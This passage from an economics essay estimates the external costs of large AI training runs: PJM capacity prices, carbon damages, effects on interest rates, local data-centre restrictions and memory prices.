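Data centres can raise the cost of electricity when a grid runs short of power stations. PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States, pays power stations to be available, at prices set by auction. Its independent market monitor estimated that data centres, including some not yet built, added $9.3 billion to the cost of these payments for 2025–26. That is about $140 per person, although businesses pay part of it.

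The two findings are compatible because most of the Berkeley data comes from years with spare capacity, while PJM's auction shows what happens when supply can't grow in time. The auction is a better guide to places where developers are building quickly now, and households there pay more even if they never use AI.

Data centres' electricity caused about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2024, by the International Energy Agency's estimate, or 0.43 tonnes per megawatt-hour. At 8 bits, the Grok 4 run needs about 270,000 megawatt-hours, as much as 25,000 American households use in a year. At the average rate, it would cause 115,000 tonnes of emissions. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate puts the harm from a tonne at $190:

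115,000 × $190 ≈ $22 million

That is about 5% of the $460 million the run would cost at rental prices. A carbon tax at that level would make sense, but it would hardly change which training runs are worth doing. On-site gas generators could raise the figure, while solar panels and batteries could greatly reduce it.

### Borrowing

AI companies also compete with other borrowers for savings. Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel argue that if a data centre earns far more than it costs, its owners will borrow at almost any interest rate, which will raise rates for everyone else. Meta has recently borrowed at 5% to 6%, and Dylan Patel thinks it would be willing to pay 8%. He guesses that other borrowers' rates will also rise by 2.5 percentage points.

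Governments with large short-term debts would suffer most. Dwarkesh Patel says the United States spends 20% of its tax revenue on interest, and that a one-point rise in interest rates would increase that to 25% over about five years. He worries more about countries such as Pakistan and Nigeria, and points to the early 1980s, when high American interest rates helped push about 40 countries into default.

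A rise of 2.5 points looks too large for the amount of borrowing. The Congressional Budget Office has estimated that American interest rates rise by about 0.02 points when government debt grows by 1% of GDP. The $5 trillion of borrowing in Dylan Patel's forecast to 2029 is about 17% of American GDP:

17 × 0.02 ≈ 0.3 percentage points

That increase would still cost a family with a new $300,000 mortgage about $1,000 in the first year. But it is an eighth of the increase Dylan Patel suggests, and even this estimate may be too high, because AI companies can borrow from savers all over the world.

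So far the borrowing has been modest. The five big technology companies sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, while the American government borrows about $2 trillion each year. Investors can also charge AI companies more for funding without charging everyone else more. According to Asianet, investors sold shares in CoreWeave and other heavily indebted data-centre companies in October 2026 because they doubted the companies would earn enough.

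The stronger version of the argument is that if AI made the whole economy grow much faster, savers would have more profitable uses for their money, and interest rates would rise by far more than the CBO's rule predicts. Poor countries with big debts and no AI industry could then default even as the world as a whole got richer. That could happen only if AI transformed the economy first, and it would result more from AI's success than from any particular training run.

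### Local restrictions

People who live near data centres put up with noise and power lines that serve customers elsewhere. Some governments have responded by restricting construction. Ireland's grid operator largely stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin in the early 2020s, and data centres were using more than a fifth of the country's electricity by 2024. Texas paused grid approvals in August 2026.

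A pause protects other customers if the grid is short of power. But it is a poor way to limit training, because a training run doesn't need to be near anyone and can move to another state or country. A pause may also push developers towards their own gas generators, which can pollute more than the grid. A 2025 Texas law addresses a shortage more directly by letting the grid operator cut off large new users in an emergency, since training runs, unlike hospitals, can stop for a few hours.

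### Do prices already account for what others lose?

A common reply is that the rent developers pay for chips already covers the uses they displace. If a biologist would pay $1.50 an hour for a chip and a developer pays $2, the developer gets it, and the $2 more than covers the value of the biologist's work. On this view, adding displacement to the cost of training would count it twice.

This is mostly right about chips that one company takes from another, but it works less well for the biologist. If her research would bring other people $10 of benefits that she can't charge for, the world loses by giving the chip to the developer, unless the training run also has large benefits that the developer can't charge for. Training runs often do, so spillovers don't automatically favour either side.

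Prices also give a rich buyer's dollar the same weight as a poor buyer's. A cloud company can pay six times as much for memory and barely change its plans, while someone on a low income may have to keep a broken phone for another year. The memory goes to whoever pays more, even though the phone may well matter more to that person than the last bit of memory does to the company.

Much of the higher price is a transfer from buyers to memory makers, not a loss to the world as a whole. TrendForce (2026) forecast DRAM sales of $618.7 billion in 2026, four times the year before. If buyers outside data centres paid for 30% of that, they would spend about $186 billion, more than the $154 billion that all buyers spent in 2025. Samsung alone took in $72.8 billion from DRAM in the third quarter, according to MegaObzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти*. Some of the extra money will pay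 for new factories, but the phone buyers who paid it get nothing back unless those factories eventually make memory cheap again.

The price of memory also doesn't always match the value of its other uses. MegaObzor reports that price limits in long-term contracts cover nearly half of the memory that cloud companies buy. A company that pays less than the market price has less reason to consider whether someone else needs the memory more. Three firms make over 90% of the world's DRAM, so they may also keep prices high by expanding slowly. If they do, buyers pay more than the memory's other uses are worth.

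Other electricity users often aren't compensated when data centres increase demand. When data centres push up prices in a PJM auction, every customer pays more, and a household can't offset its larger bill by selling its place on the grid to the developer. Regulators could fix this by charging data centres for the power stations and wires that their demand requires. Developers could easily afford the charge, since power is a small part of what a data centre costs.
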